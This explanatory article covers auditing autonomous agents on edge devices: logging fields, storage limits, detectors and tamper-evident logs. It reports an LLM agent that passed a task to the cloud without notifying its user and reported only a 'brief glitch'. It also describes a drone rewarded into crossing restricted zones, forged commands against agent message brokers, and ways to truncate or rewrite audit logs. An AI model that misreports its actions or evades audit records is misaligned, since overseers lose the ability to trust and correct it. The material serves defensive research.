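# Auditing the decisions of autonomous agents on edge devices

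## What does it mean to audit an agent that runs on a small device?

An edge device is a computer, such as a soil sensor, robot vacuum cleaner, delivery drone or phone, that acts where its data is collected and has limited memory, power and connectivity. An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Auditing an agent means reconstructing what it did, checking this against the rules that applied, and working out who or what was responsible. Agents on edge devices already act in large numbers, mostly with nobody watching. Amazon's delivery drones, which the company describes as highly autonomous, fly nearly 6,000 times a day, according to CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*.

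On 11 December 2025 an experimental drone began a test flight over Salisbury Plain in southern England. Shortly after launch the ground station lost command and control, and the drone flew out of its geofence, the boundary its operator had set. Attempts to recover navigation failed. Once the crew had confirmed that the drone was not over a populated area, they ended the flight and it fell to the ground. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a bulletin from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traces the breach to a faulty navigation module, which got stuck and could not switch to another source of position such as GPS. The operator could not determine whether the fault lay in hardware or software.

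*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes five questions for auditing an agent: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. The questions were written mainly for office agents on servers, but they apply equally well to a drone. At Salisbury, the course of the flight and the broken rule are both clear. Responsibility can be traced to one module, but no further. The AAIB worked from a form that the pilot had submitted, and the company that built the module also examined the wreck. Nothing suggests that anyone distorted the findings, but an outsider has little evidence to check them against. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises the same objection to the usual monitoring tools for server agents. These tools assume that one party both writes and reads the logs, and they leave that party free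 to change them.

Nian and colleagues also distinguish auditing, which is the investigator's work, from auditability, which is a property of the system. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to succeed. Designers settle this before the device is deployed.

### Three kinds of agent

The simplest agent is a fixed control program. Its programmers wrote every rule, often as a state machine, which lists the situations the device can be in and the conditions for moving between them. A typical rule in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) is "Stop the motor if vibration passes this threshold." Given the program and the sensor readings, an auditor can usually replay the decision and find the line of code that produced it.

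A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. Training sets the numbers inside it, by trial and error or from examples, and no line in it corresponds to a rule. An auditor with the same network and inputs can rerun it and reproduce a choice, but will not find a written reason for that choice.

The third kind is a language model that calls tools. The model receives a goal in words and issues requests that other software carries out, such as switching on a light or sending a message. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, ran three such agents on a phone, a Mac mini and a small PC, where they controlled real lights and switches. The agent programs ran on these machines, while the models mostly ran in the cloud. The order of steps matters a great deal for these agents. *Agent Flight Recorder*,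 which covers servers, identifies wrong sequences of actions, rather than wrong answers, as the dominant failure. An agent's trajectory is the whole ordered sequence of steps it takes in one task.

An agent may even switch models in the middle of a task. In *Disconnected but resilient*, Meyer and Larmanjat (2026) recommend that drones and robots use a large model in the cloud and fall back on a smaller one on board when the link drops. Zhan and colleagues triggered the opposite switch by sending the phone's agent 109 KB of sensor data, more than its local model could take in. The agent software passed the job to a cloud provider without notifying the user, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch".

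### What the devices can hold

*Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026) sorts devices by memory and describes their typical power draw. The Internet Engineering Steering Group approved it for publication in July 2026 (IESG, *Document Action*, 2026). The table gives Bormann's rough figures for three kinds of machine, with the agents that fit on each. A kibibyte (KiB) is 1,024 bytes, and a gibibyte (GiB) is about a million kibibytes.

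| Device | Working memory | Program storage | Sustained power | Agents it can run by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small microcontroller | 10–50 KiB | 100–250 KiB | microwatts to milliwatts | fixed programs, very small neural networks |
| Drone's mission computer (Raspberry Pi class) | 0.5–1 GiB, more on newer boards | rarely a limit | watts | learned policies, small language models |
| Phone or personal computer | 1–4 GiB (phone), 4–32 GiB (laptop) | rarely a limit | watts | language models that call tools |

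Larger microcontrollers have several hundred KiB of memory, which is still far too little for a useful language model. In Rüb and Gerhards's design, the microcontroller therefore collects readings, runs a few hard-coded safety reflexes, and sends anything complicated to an agent in the cloud. Each round trip takes 100 to 500 milliseconds. An audit of such a system has to cover both the microcontroller and the cloud agent.

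### Why this is harder than in a data centre

An auditor of edge devices cannot count on mains power, a permanent connection, plenty of disk space or a locked door, all of which a server has.

Storage is the first resource to run out when a small device keeps a detailed audit log. In *Ellipsis*, Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues (2022) ran a common drone autopilot on a Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 GB of memory and turned on Linux Audit, the standard tool for recording programs' requests to the operating system. With the main control loop running 400 times a second, the log grew by roughly 925 MB in 250 seconds. An hour of flight at that rate would produce about 13 GB. The average record took 527 bytes, so a microcontroller with 50 KiB of memory could hold fewer than a hundred, and they would leave no room for the program's own data.

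The log also lacked completeness, the property that every relevant event reaches it. At every loop rate above 100 per second, Linux Audit lost events because records arrived faster than the system could write them to disk. The researchers had already enlarged the buffer to the largest size the board could handle without hanging. Limited capacity alone caused these losses, with no attacker involved.

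Deadlines make this worse. The autopilot runs its loop for keeping the aircraft level 400 times a second, which allows 2.5 milliseconds per loop, and writing records takes some of that time. *Agentic Edge AI*, a survey by Huq and Reyes from the security company Trend Micro, says vehicles have to close their control loops within 100 milliseconds. Anyone who hopes to stop an action also has a deadline. In Zhan and colleagues' home, a command took 117 milliseconds on average to travel from the agent to a confirmed change in the device. A monitoring program could in principle stop a door lock, which needs about 500 milliseconds to move, but a solid-state relay switches in under 5 milliseconds, before any monitor has seen the command.

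An audit also depends on the device's network link. When Zhan and colleagues switched off the phone's Wi-Fi, it was unreachable for 35.7 seconds until it reconnected by another path, and in that time it could neither receive orders nor send logs. An attacker who can disturb the network can choose when this gap occurs. Some links are far slower than home Wi-Fi. At 10 bits per second, a rate included in Bormann's classes, a 150-byte message takes two minutes. Satellite operators cannot look into a satellite's memory after launch and rely on the logs it sends down over a limited link. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) found that in cFS, a widely used flight software framework, any application on board can have events discarded before transmission.

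Batteries limit how much data a device can send even over a good link, because the radio often uses a large share of the device's energy. Timekeeping is a less obvious problem. Bormann notes that some devices lose track of time when they sleep, which makes it hard to align their records with those from other sources.

Finally, someone with physical access to the device could tamper with the evidence on it. Zhan and colleagues include stealing a phone and connecting a debugging cable among the methods an attacker might use, and an owner who fears blame after an accident has the same access as a thief. Accidents can also destroy or lose evidence. The AAIB (2026) lists a drone whose motors stopped over a Welsh bay in April, which was too badly damaged for anyone to tell why they stopped, and a model aircraft that lost its radio link in May and has not been found.

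### Unauthorised, unintended and malicious actions

In January 2026, Singapore's regulator issued a framework for AI agents and warned of "unauthorised or erroneous actions", Computer Weekly reported. These are two different kinds of action, and it helps to add a third.

An action is unauthorised if it falls outside limits that someone wrote down beforehand. In March 2025, one drone in a swarm of 540 over Durham climbed to 196 metres, beyond its geofence. The AAIB reports that the operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had made the drone's estimate of its position inaccurate. An auditor needs only the written limit and a reliable record of the drone's position to establish that the action was unauthorised.

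An unintended action is one that the developer, operator or user did not want, whether or not the limits allowed it. In 2026 an Amazon drone made a delivery to a garden near Detroit, then rose into a cable, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. CNN mentions no rule that the drone broke, though the Federal Aviation Administration is investigating. Checking only the written limits would not have revealed the problem.

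A malicious action is one caused by someone who wants the harm. Zhan and colleagues sent forged commands to the message broker, the program that passes messages between the agents in their test home. Some commands had no sender, some had a false one, one repeated an old message, and one went straight to a safety channel. The broker accepted them all, so it would also have accepted a burglar's forged command to unlock the door.

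These categories overlap. Meyer and Larmanjat imagine a drone that cuts through a restricted zone because its developers reward it for short flights. Its action is unauthorised and unintended, but not malicious. A thief with a stolen password may open a door at an hour when the rules permit it, which is malicious but, on paper, authorised. An auditor can check the recorded limits and ask people what they wanted, but intention to harm is much harder to establish, because an attack and a fault can leave the same traces. In November 2024, a survey drone on the Isle of Man lost its data link and failed to return home as it was set to do. The pilot suspected interference from a nearby telecommunications tower, the AAIB notes, but deliberate jamming might have looked the same.

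### Logging, detection and verification

Logging means recording events, with each record describing one action or decision and its circumstances. Detection means looking for trouble, usually with an anomaly detector, a program that flags behaviour that differs from a learned or specified norm. In verification, a remote party (the verifier) checks evidence from the device (the prover) to determine whether the records are unaltered and whether the device ran the program it should have run.

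A system can do one of these well and still fail at the others. Zhan and colleagues checked 100 commands from their own agents and found that the log recorded the sender, time, type and details of every one. But the system also accepted a false sender name, so a complete record could have pointed to the wrong agent.

One of the standard tools for verification is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, often 32 bytes. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. A log becomes tamper-evident when each record includes the fingerprint of the one before it. Later changes can then be detected, though not prevented, as long as the person making them can't alter the latest fingerprint.

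A message authentication code is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The receiver recomputes the tag and checks that it matches the one sent. A forger without the key cannot produce a matching tag. Because both sides hold the key, either could have made the tag, so it cannot settle a dispute between them over who wrote the message.

A digital signature removes that difficulty by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one. A signature takes considerably more computation than an authentication code, enough to matter on a microcontroller with a small battery.

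A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the main operating system cannot read or alter. It can protect keys and run small programs even after an attacker has taken over the rest of the device, provided its design has no flaw. It can also support attestation, a signed report about what software a device holds or has run. Bormann treats such hardware as optional, and the simplest devices have none.

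None of these tools ensures that a record is true. If the Salisbury drone had signed each position its faulty module computed, the wrong positions would still have had valid signatures.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flights, of which 100 really were harmful. The counts are invented for the arithmetic.

| | Detector raised an alarm | Detector stayed silent | Total |
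|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flights | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless flights | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful flights that the detector caught: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless flights that set off an alarm anyway: 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that were right. There were 288 alarms and 90 of them were right, which makes 31%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number,

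F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and here comes to 0.46. It is low whenever either ingredient is low, and it ignores the 9,702 harmless flights that passed without an alarm.

In this example, the detector's accuracy, the share of all flights it judged correctly, is 98%. A detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99%, because only 1% of flights are harmful. Precision falls as this base rate falls. If harmful flights were ten times rarer and the detector just as good, only about 4% of its alarms would be right. On a fleet that makes 6,000 flights a day, a false positive rate of 2% means up to 120 false alarms daily, and someone has to look into each of them.

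## What has to be recorded, and how much of it fits on the device?

To reconstruct a decision after an alarm or an accident, an investigator needs the device to have recorded what information the agent had, what it tried to do, which limits applied at the time, what happened as a result, and which software version was running. A log entry such as "front door unlocked, 14:02" records only the result.

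### Eight fields for one action

*Agent Flight Recorder* proposes an event record with eight fields that cover all of this. The record was designed with server agents in mind, such as a coding agent that deletes a company's live database, but the fields suit a phone that controls a house just as well. The table fills them in for an invented case in which a language-model agent on a phone reads an email about a delivery and unlocks the front door.

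| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | the action the model proposed | unlock front door for 60 seconds |
| Policy evaluation | the rules that checked the proposal, their version and their verdict | door rule, version 12: ask a person |
| Human approval | who approved, when, and the question they saw | Ana, 14:02:10, "Unlock front door for 60 seconds?" |
| Execution | the exact command that went out | unlock front door for 600 seconds |
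| Effects | the result, change of state or error | lock reports open, 14:02:12 |
| Context provenance | the material the agent had read, with fingerprints, and whether this was a test or live | email of 13:58; live |
| Code provenance | fingerprints of the agent program, its tools and add-ons | agent 3.1, lock tool 1.4 |
| Delegation provenance | which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | calendar agent, "today's deliveries" |

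The model proposed 60 seconds and Ana approved that, but the lock received 600. The error therefore arose after the approval, most likely in the lock tool. An investigator with only the lock's log would see that the door stood open for ten minutes, but couldn't tell whether the model, Ana or the tool was at fault. The investigator can also use the context field to trace the request back to the email, which matters if a burglar wrote it.

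To test how much the fields help, the designers planted failures in synthetic logs and searched for them. When they looked for the rule check that had examined a destructive command, a keyword search returned 79 events, only one of them correct (a precision of 0.013). When they checked whether one agent had delegated the action to another, text search returned 13 events, again with one correct (0.077). Searches on the named fields returned only the correct event both times (1.0). Text search also failed completely to rebuild the chain of events from a poisoned document to the harmful action, because the plain log had no pointers linking one event to the next.

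The test favours the new format because the same people designed the format, planted the failures and wrote the questions, and because they compared it with basic logging rather than a mature audit product. Still, a keyword does appear in many events unrelated to the question, and the same problem would occur on a phone.

### What a robot's record needs

A robot can do harm without making a tool call, for example when a wheel slips. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. The box continuously records sensor inputs, outputs to the actuators (motors and other moving parts) and the robot's internal status.

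For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, their list includes compressed camera images, screen touches, joint positions, battery level, network status, the robot's location in the room and its high-level decisions. Ideally the box would also keep the audio of each spoken command and the speech recogniser's transcript, so that an investigator could tell a bad order from a misheard one.

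*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea of an ethical black box into a draft standard. Its sample record, from a small wheeled robot, contains the readings of eight infrared sensors (six at 0.05, the other two at 0.23 and 0.15), the angles of both wheels, and a decision code. The code is 0020, "obstacle detected", because the robot was turning left to avoid something on its right.

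The format has separate fields for an actuator's commanded position and the position it reached. A gap between them suggests a jammed motor or an outside force rather than a bad decision. Another field records the time on the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's. A tool-using agent mostly doesn't need such measurements, because a software call normally returns a result or an error.

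However, the draft has no dedicated fields for rule checks, human approvals or delegation, and none for a fingerprint of the control software. A household robot run by a language model would need both sets of fields. The draft also makes almost every operational field optional, including the decision, so a black box could comply while recording little more than the time. Manufacturers can choose what the decision codes mean.

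Most drones, especially industrial ones, already log flight status, sensor readings, actuator outputs and configuration settings, according to *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025). These logs cover the physical part of an audit record.

Even a good recording may not explain an accident. The 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues describes an invented case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls at home and her robot fails to call for help. The black box shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub around that time and that its camera and other sensors were producing bad data, but it has no record of the fall. The investigators learn the likely reason for the bad data by interviewing the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot down with disinfectant.

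### Should the log include the model's reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers disagree about whether to keep it. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out and records only the proposed action, arguing that reasoning text varies too much between providers and model versions to serve as a stable record. The reasoning can also expose private information or trade secrets, and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

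By contrast, Google's guidance on secure agents recommends recording intermediate reasoning steps where feasible. The argument for keeping them is that a list of actions cannot show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected or how a document influenced it. In the door example, the record proves that the agent read the email before it proposed to unlock the door, but not whether it acted because of the email or because of the calendar agent's request. For similar reasons, the draft robot standard has room for a reason beside each decision code.

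A thousand words of reasoning also take up about 6 KB, as much as twelve of the Flight Recorder's events, which matters on a small device. And the reasoning may not be a faithful account of how the model decided. One compromise would be to keep the reasoning only for consequential actions, encrypt it, and delete it after a fixed period. That would save space and limit the privacy risk, but it wouldn't help where a contract forbids logging altogether.

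The dispute concerns only language models, since the other kinds of agent produce no written reasoning. But to rerun a learned robot policy, an investigator needs the exact sensor inputs, which take up far more space in a log than text.

### A storage budget

Suppose an agent produces 100,000 events a day, slightly more than one a second, and each takes 512 bytes, the size of a Flight Recorder event with all its tamper protection. Then

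100,000 × 512 bytes = 51.2 MB a day.

A 32 GB memory card would hold 625 days of this, so a phone or a drone's mission computer has plenty of room. A microcontroller does not. If it could set aside 64 KiB for the log, which is more than the smallest ones have in total, it would hold

65,536 ÷ 512 = 128 events,

or less than two minutes' worth.

Sending the log away is also difficult over a slow link. At 1 kbit/s, with the link open all day and carrying nothing else, the device could send

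1,000 × 86,400 ÷ 8 = 10.8 million bytes, or 10.8 MB a day.

The link can carry about a fifth of the log, so the backlog would grow by 40 MB a day. In the Flight Recorder's tests, plain records without the eight fields or the tamper protection took 272 bytes each, and even those would total two and a half times what the link can carry.

Sensor data takes up far more space. *ros2probe* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists typical data rates for robots that run ROS 2, the most widely used software for passing messages between a robot's programs. The table shows how quickly each stream would fill the 32 GB card, ignoring limits on write speed.

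| What the device records | Data rate | Time to fill 32 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Agent events, 100,000 a day | 0.005 Mbit/s | 625 days |
| Motion sensor, 200 readings a second | 0.72 Mbit/s | 4 days |
| One camera, compressed | 36 Mbit/s | 2 hours |
| One laser scanner (lidar), smaller model | 103 Mbit/s | 41 minutes |
| Full sensor set of a self-driving vehicle | 830 Mbit/s | 5 minutes |

A single camera's compressed output takes up as much space in about 11 seconds as the agent's events do in a day. Any device larger than a microcontroller therefore has room for all of the agent's decisions, but not for everything the agent saw when it made them.

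### What recording costs the robot

Recording also takes processing time. *Boxi* (2025) describes a sensor unit for research robots with several small computers on board. While recording raw sensor data, two of them, an Nvidia Jetson and a NUC, used 72% and 49% of their processor capacity, respectively. These figures include the programs that run the sensors, so recording alone uses less.

The Flight Recorder typically took 48 microseconds per event on an Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. Every hundredth event took about 4 milliseconds because the recorder also sealed a batch. A drone autopilot with 2.5 milliseconds per control loop would have to seal batches outside the loop, and its processor would probably be slower than the Apple computer's.

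Storage can be too slow as well as too small. Yu and colleagues tried to record 500 messages of 64 KiB each per second on a Raspberry Pi 4. The memory card could not write them fast enough, so unwritten messages accumulated in working memory. The researchers could not run the test at 1,000 messages per second.

They also found two more worrying problems with the standard ROS 2 recorder. First, it subscribes to messages like any other program, so the sender has to transmit an extra copy of each one. Second, the recording doesn't show which messages the receiving program got. When the researchers set a link to drop 10% of traffic, the program and the recorder lost similar numbers of messages, but the recording contained about 91% of those the program had missed. After a collision, an investigator could see a clear picture of the obstacle in the recording and wrongly conclude that the robot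 had received it.

The extra copies can also cause the original messages to be lost. In a test between two laptops on a wired network, the full self-driving workload ran without losses until the researchers switched on the standard recorder. The receiving program then lost 75.5% of its messages. A recorder that causes such losses could contribute to an accident.

The draft standard for the ethical black box rules out such interference by allowing data to flow only from the robot to the recorder. Yu and colleagues' tool, ros2probe, comes close to meeting this requirement by reading the copies of messages already on their way to the receiving program. In the same wired test it caused no losses, and on the lossy link it recorded exactly the messages that the program received. However, it can only record messages that cross a network connection in one particular format.

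### Ways to record less

The simplest way to save space is a ring buffer, which overwrites the oldest record when it is full. Aircraft recorders work this way and typically keep 17 to 25 hours, while some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds, according to the 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues. A ring buffer therefore loses the earliest events, and an intruder can destroy evidence by triggering harmless events until their records overwrite the incriminating ones.

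When recording around a trigger, the device keeps overwriting old data in the buffer until something happens, such as a hard jolt. It then saves the buffer's contents and a short stretch of what follows. This makes it practical to record video, but the recording can miss the decisive moment if the cause came before the oldest data in the buffer. In the door example, the agent read the email at 13:58 and unlocked the door at 14:02. At slightly more than one event a second, over 250 events separate the two, so a buffer of 128 events would no longer contain the email.

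The trigger may also never fire. If Rose's robot had saved data only on detecting a fall, it would have saved nothing, because the faults that stopped it from calling for help would have stopped the trigger too. Saving the buffer before every consequential action, such as unlocking a door, is safer than waiting for signs of harm, but it takes more storage and still misses harm from failing to act, as in Rose's case.

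Sampling means recording only at intervals. The draft standard suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds, camera images every 10 seconds, and user commands as they occur. That may be enough for a slow indoor robot. But in the 2 seconds between motor records, a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 30 metres, and an autopilot running 400 loops a second makes 800 rounds of corrections.

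A device can also skip readings that have barely changed. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a black box of this kind, built from a Raspberry Pi for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital. Its filters can ignore insignificant changes and limit how often each source writes to the log. An investigator who finds a gap in the log may not know whether the reading was steady, the sensor had failed or a record was lost. Recording at regular intervals that the sensor still works would help to distinguish these cases.

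Summaries can save a lot of log space when a program repeats itself. Bansal and colleagues studied a drone autopilot whose main task made the same sequence of 14 requests to the operating system in 95% of its loops. Their system, Ellipsis, learns such sequences before deployment. It then writes a single record for each loop that matches in content and timing, and logs every request in full if a loop deviates. This cut the log by 80%, or by 93% when one record could cover several matching loops in a row. Unlike the standard tool, Ellipsis lost no events in these tests, even at 400 loops a second. When the researchers attacked the autopilot by overwriting its throttle signals, the log kept the malicious requests in detail.

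The summaries lose the exact time of each request and the fine-grained order of requests from different tasks, which could matter when two tasks interfere. Ellipsis also treats any activity recorded during training as normal, so the summaries would hide an intruder who was already there. Language-model agents repeat themselves much less than an autopilot, so the savings for them would probably be smaller.

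Finally, a device can store its log and send it later. Mitrevski and colleagues planned to copy each robot's data to a central server after it finished a mission and returned to its charging station. This loses no detail as long as the robot comes back and its storage does not fill up first. If the robot crashes into the sea or someone steals it, the log is lost too. A device with a slow link can reduce this risk by sending its decisions first and its sensor data later.

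## How can a device keep a log that nobody can quietly rewrite?

Anyone who can write to a log can usually also change it. In the door example, the person responsible for the lock tool might want the log to show 60 seconds instead of 600, and a burglar would want to remove the email. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that this problem would not arise if the device could send every record to a safe server immediately. But drones and sensors often lack the connection to do this, and their records may sit on the device for hours before anyone else has a copy.

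The cryptographic methods in this section make changes to the log detectable, but they cannot stop someone from deleting records. Only hardware that can write but not erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printer, can do that.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it. For entry 500 the device computes

Y₅₀₀ = hash(Y₄₉₉, entry 500).

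*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, chains its decisions this way. Each fingerprint covers the step number, the decision (accept, reject or ask for approval) and a digest of the evidence behind it.

If someone alters entry 300, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 301. But a hash function uses no secret, so the same person can recompute the fingerprints of entries 300 to 500 in a fraction of a second and produce a valid chain. *AuthGuard-R* notes that they could also delete the log and start a new one. A chain alone therefore protects the log only if the person altering it can't recompute the fingerprints, or if someone else has kept a later fingerprint.

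### Keys that the device erases

Adding a message authentication code to each entry stops anyone without the secret key from forging entries, but it doesn't protect the log from an intruder who takes over the device. The device needs the key to write its log, so the intruder finds the key there and can forge old entries as easily as new ones.

In the late 1990s Schneier and Kelsey proposed changing the key after every entry. The device and a trusted server start with a shared secret key, A₁. When the device writes entry 500, it computes a tag from the current key and the chain's fingerprint, and then derives the next key:

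tag₅₀₀ = MAC(A₅₀₀, Y₅₀₀)

A₅₀₁ = hash(A₅₀₀)

The device then overwrites A₅₀₀. Computing A₅₀₁ from A₅₀₀ takes one hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover A₅₀₀ from A₅₀₁. The server still has A₁, so it can work out every later key and check every tag.

Suppose an intruder takes over the device just after entry 500 and finds A₅₀₁ in its memory. The table shows what they can do before the server has seen any of the log.

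| What the intruder tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Write false entries from 501 onwards | It works, and the tags are valid |
| Change entry 300 | The tag needs A₃₀₀, which no longer exists on the device, so the server notices |
| Delete entries 481 to 500 and continue from 481 | The new entry 481 needs A₄₈₁, so the server notices |
| Delete entries 481 to 500 and write nothing more | The server sees a valid log of 480 entries and may suspect nothing |
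| Read entries 1 to 500 | Impossible if the device encrypted them, because each encryption key came from an erased key |

If the intruder arrives a moment earlier, before the device has replaced A₅₀₀, they can forge entry 500 as well.

Truncation attacks, which delete a log's newest entries, are a serious threat because those entries are the most likely to show the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey have the device write a closing record when it finishes a log, which makes later truncation detectable. That doesn't help much with a drone that crashes, because an untampered log would then lack a closing record too.

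Ma and Tsudik describe another attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. Suppose the device last uploaded its log at entry 400 and an intruder breaks in after entry 500. The intruder rewrites entries 401 to 500 and recomputes their fingerprints, which needs no key, then writes entries 501 to 520 with valid tags. An inspector copies the log at entry 520 and, to save time, asks the server to check only the newest tag, which passes. The server detects the forgery only if it checks every tag, because the old tags on entries 401 to 500 no longer match.

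A fingerprint and a tag add 64 bytes to each entry, which Ma and Tsudik consider impractical for sensors and medical implants. They proposed merging all the tags or signatures into one, which would save space and reveal truncation. But *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) reports that another researcher later found ways to recover secret keys and forge logs in two versions of their scheme.

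The owner is harder to guard against than an intruder. Evolving keys protect the log only if the device erases the old ones, and an owner who controls the device's software from the first day can keep a copy of A₁ and rewrite the log at any time.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain against the latest fingerprint, an auditor needs all the entries after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The device fingerprints each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. With eight entries, the steps are

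h₁₂ = hash(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈

h₁₂₃₄ = hash(h₁₂, h₃₄), and likewise h₅₆₇₈

root = hash(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈).

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the device sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the fingerprints h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, then combines that with h₁₂ and the result with h₅₆₇₈. If this gives the root that the auditor already has, the entry is genuine.

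The proof needs one fingerprint for each level of the tree, and every extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Thirteen levels hold 2¹³ = 8,192 entries and fourteen hold 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so a log of 10,000 entries needs fourteen:

14 × 32 bytes = 448 bytes.

Over a slow link of 1 kbit/s, a device can send a 512-byte entry and its proof in about 8 seconds, while sending the whole log of 10,000 such entries would take more than 11 hours. The auditor also doesn't have to see any other entry, which helps when the log contains private information.

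Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, argue that a logger should have to prove both that individual events are still present and that its current log agrees with what it showed in the past. A consistency proof establishes the second. Suppose an auditor noted the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The old root, h₁₂₃₄, is also a branch of the new tree, so the device only has to send h₅₆₇₈. If combining the old root with h₅₆₇₈ gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Logs of other lengths take a few more fingerprints, but the proof stays about as short as an inclusion proof.

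An auditor can check a log of any length by keeping 32 bytes from the last visit. If the auditor hasn't kept those bytes, a Merkle tree is no safer than a bare chain, because an intruder can change an entry and rebuild the tree.

### Anchors and the window between them

An anchor is a copy of the log's current fingerprint, such as a Merkle root, kept where the log's holder cannot change it. Suppose the device anchors its log after every 100 events, and an intruder breaks in at event 470. The intruder cannot quietly change events 1 to 400, because the log would no longer match the last anchor. But they can rewrite events 401 to 470, and the next anchor will match the false version. Evolving keys would protect these 70 events from forgery but not from truncation, so it makes sense to use both anchors and evolving keys.

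The interval between anchors sets the size of this window. *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action when the risk is high, and once per mission in a low-risk simulator. A device that is often offline can anchor only when it has a connection. At one event a second, a drone that flies for four hours without a link accumulates 14,400 unanchored events. An attacker who can jam the link can make the window longer.

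Anchors also guard against a company keeping two logs that share the same beginning and showing one to its insurer and the other to a regulator. Both logs would pass every check described so far, but once the company has anchored one of these forks, the other won't match the anchor.

### Three systems and the machines that ran them

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that records what AI agents do on a personal computer. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks it against the agent's permissions and a budget and adds it to a Merkle tree. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) builds a similar tree for logs from sensors and other connected devices. *Agent Flight Recorder* combines a hash chain, a Merkle tree for each batch of 100 events, and anchors on a blockchain.

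None of these three ran on a small device. The closest tests come from Shepherd and colleagues, who kept a log inside the trusted execution environment of an ARM development board, and from *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on protecting passwords that also times authentication codes on microcontrollers.

| System | Test machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Apple computer, 16 GB of memory | about 48 microseconds per event |
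| PunkGo | desktop PC, 64 GB | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action; about 400 actions a second |
| Yağız and colleagues | Intel workstation, 32 GB | over 130,000 entries a second |
| Shepherd and colleagues | eight-core ARM board at 1.2 GHz, 2 GB | 430 to 625 entries a second |
| One authentication code, from *ARMOR* | Cortex-M4 and ESP32 microcontrollers | 337 and 125 microseconds |

The speeds are not directly comparable because PunkGo spends most of its time saving each action to disk, while Yağız and colleagues hash synthetic entries in large batches. Their program used about 4.2 MB of memory for 10,000 entries, roughly 80 times the memory of a 50 KiB microcontroller. They say that tests on a Raspberry Pi or an ESP32 are still to come, and that very small devices would need a version in a language other than Python.

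Computing a tag on the microcontroller takes 337 microseconds, which is negligible for an agent that logs one event a second. In an autopilot loop of 2.5 milliseconds, it would use 13% of the time, and hashing the record itself would add to that. A chip with built-in hashing hardware might be faster.

Signing is much slower than computing an authentication code (20 milliseconds versus 0.056 on the ARM board), so Shepherd and colleagues sign a whole block of entries at once. Encrypting a block for storage took another 116 milliseconds. Their system ran faster when it kept more blocks in memory before storing them, but a power failure would then destroy up to 5,000 entries. The protected log also took up about five times as much space as the original.

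#### What the tamper tests covered

To test the *Agent Flight Recorder*, its designers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The hash chain alone caught every reordering but missed an edit or deletion of the last event, because no later entry existed to expose it. Adding Merkle trees caught those changes but still missed every fork. With anchors as well, the system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with no false alarms.

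Yağız and colleagues altered between 1% and 50% of the entries in a log and detected every change. A sound hash function should achieve this when the root is safe, so the result is stronger evidence that the code is free of programming errors than that the log is secure. An earlier version of their test did contain such an error, which counted each detected change twice and produced a reported accuracy above 100%.

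Zhang tested PunkGo by changing the third of five events directly in its database, and the proof for that event then failed. But the test compared the event with the tree's original root, and someone with full administrative control of the computer could replace that root by stopping PunkGo, changing the database and rebuilding the whole tree. Zhang states that PunkGo has no defence against this and does not yet use outside anchors, though it can export signed roots for that purpose. The owner of a personal computer normally has this control, so PunkGo protects the owner if the agent tampers with the log, but it doesn't protect other people if the owner does.

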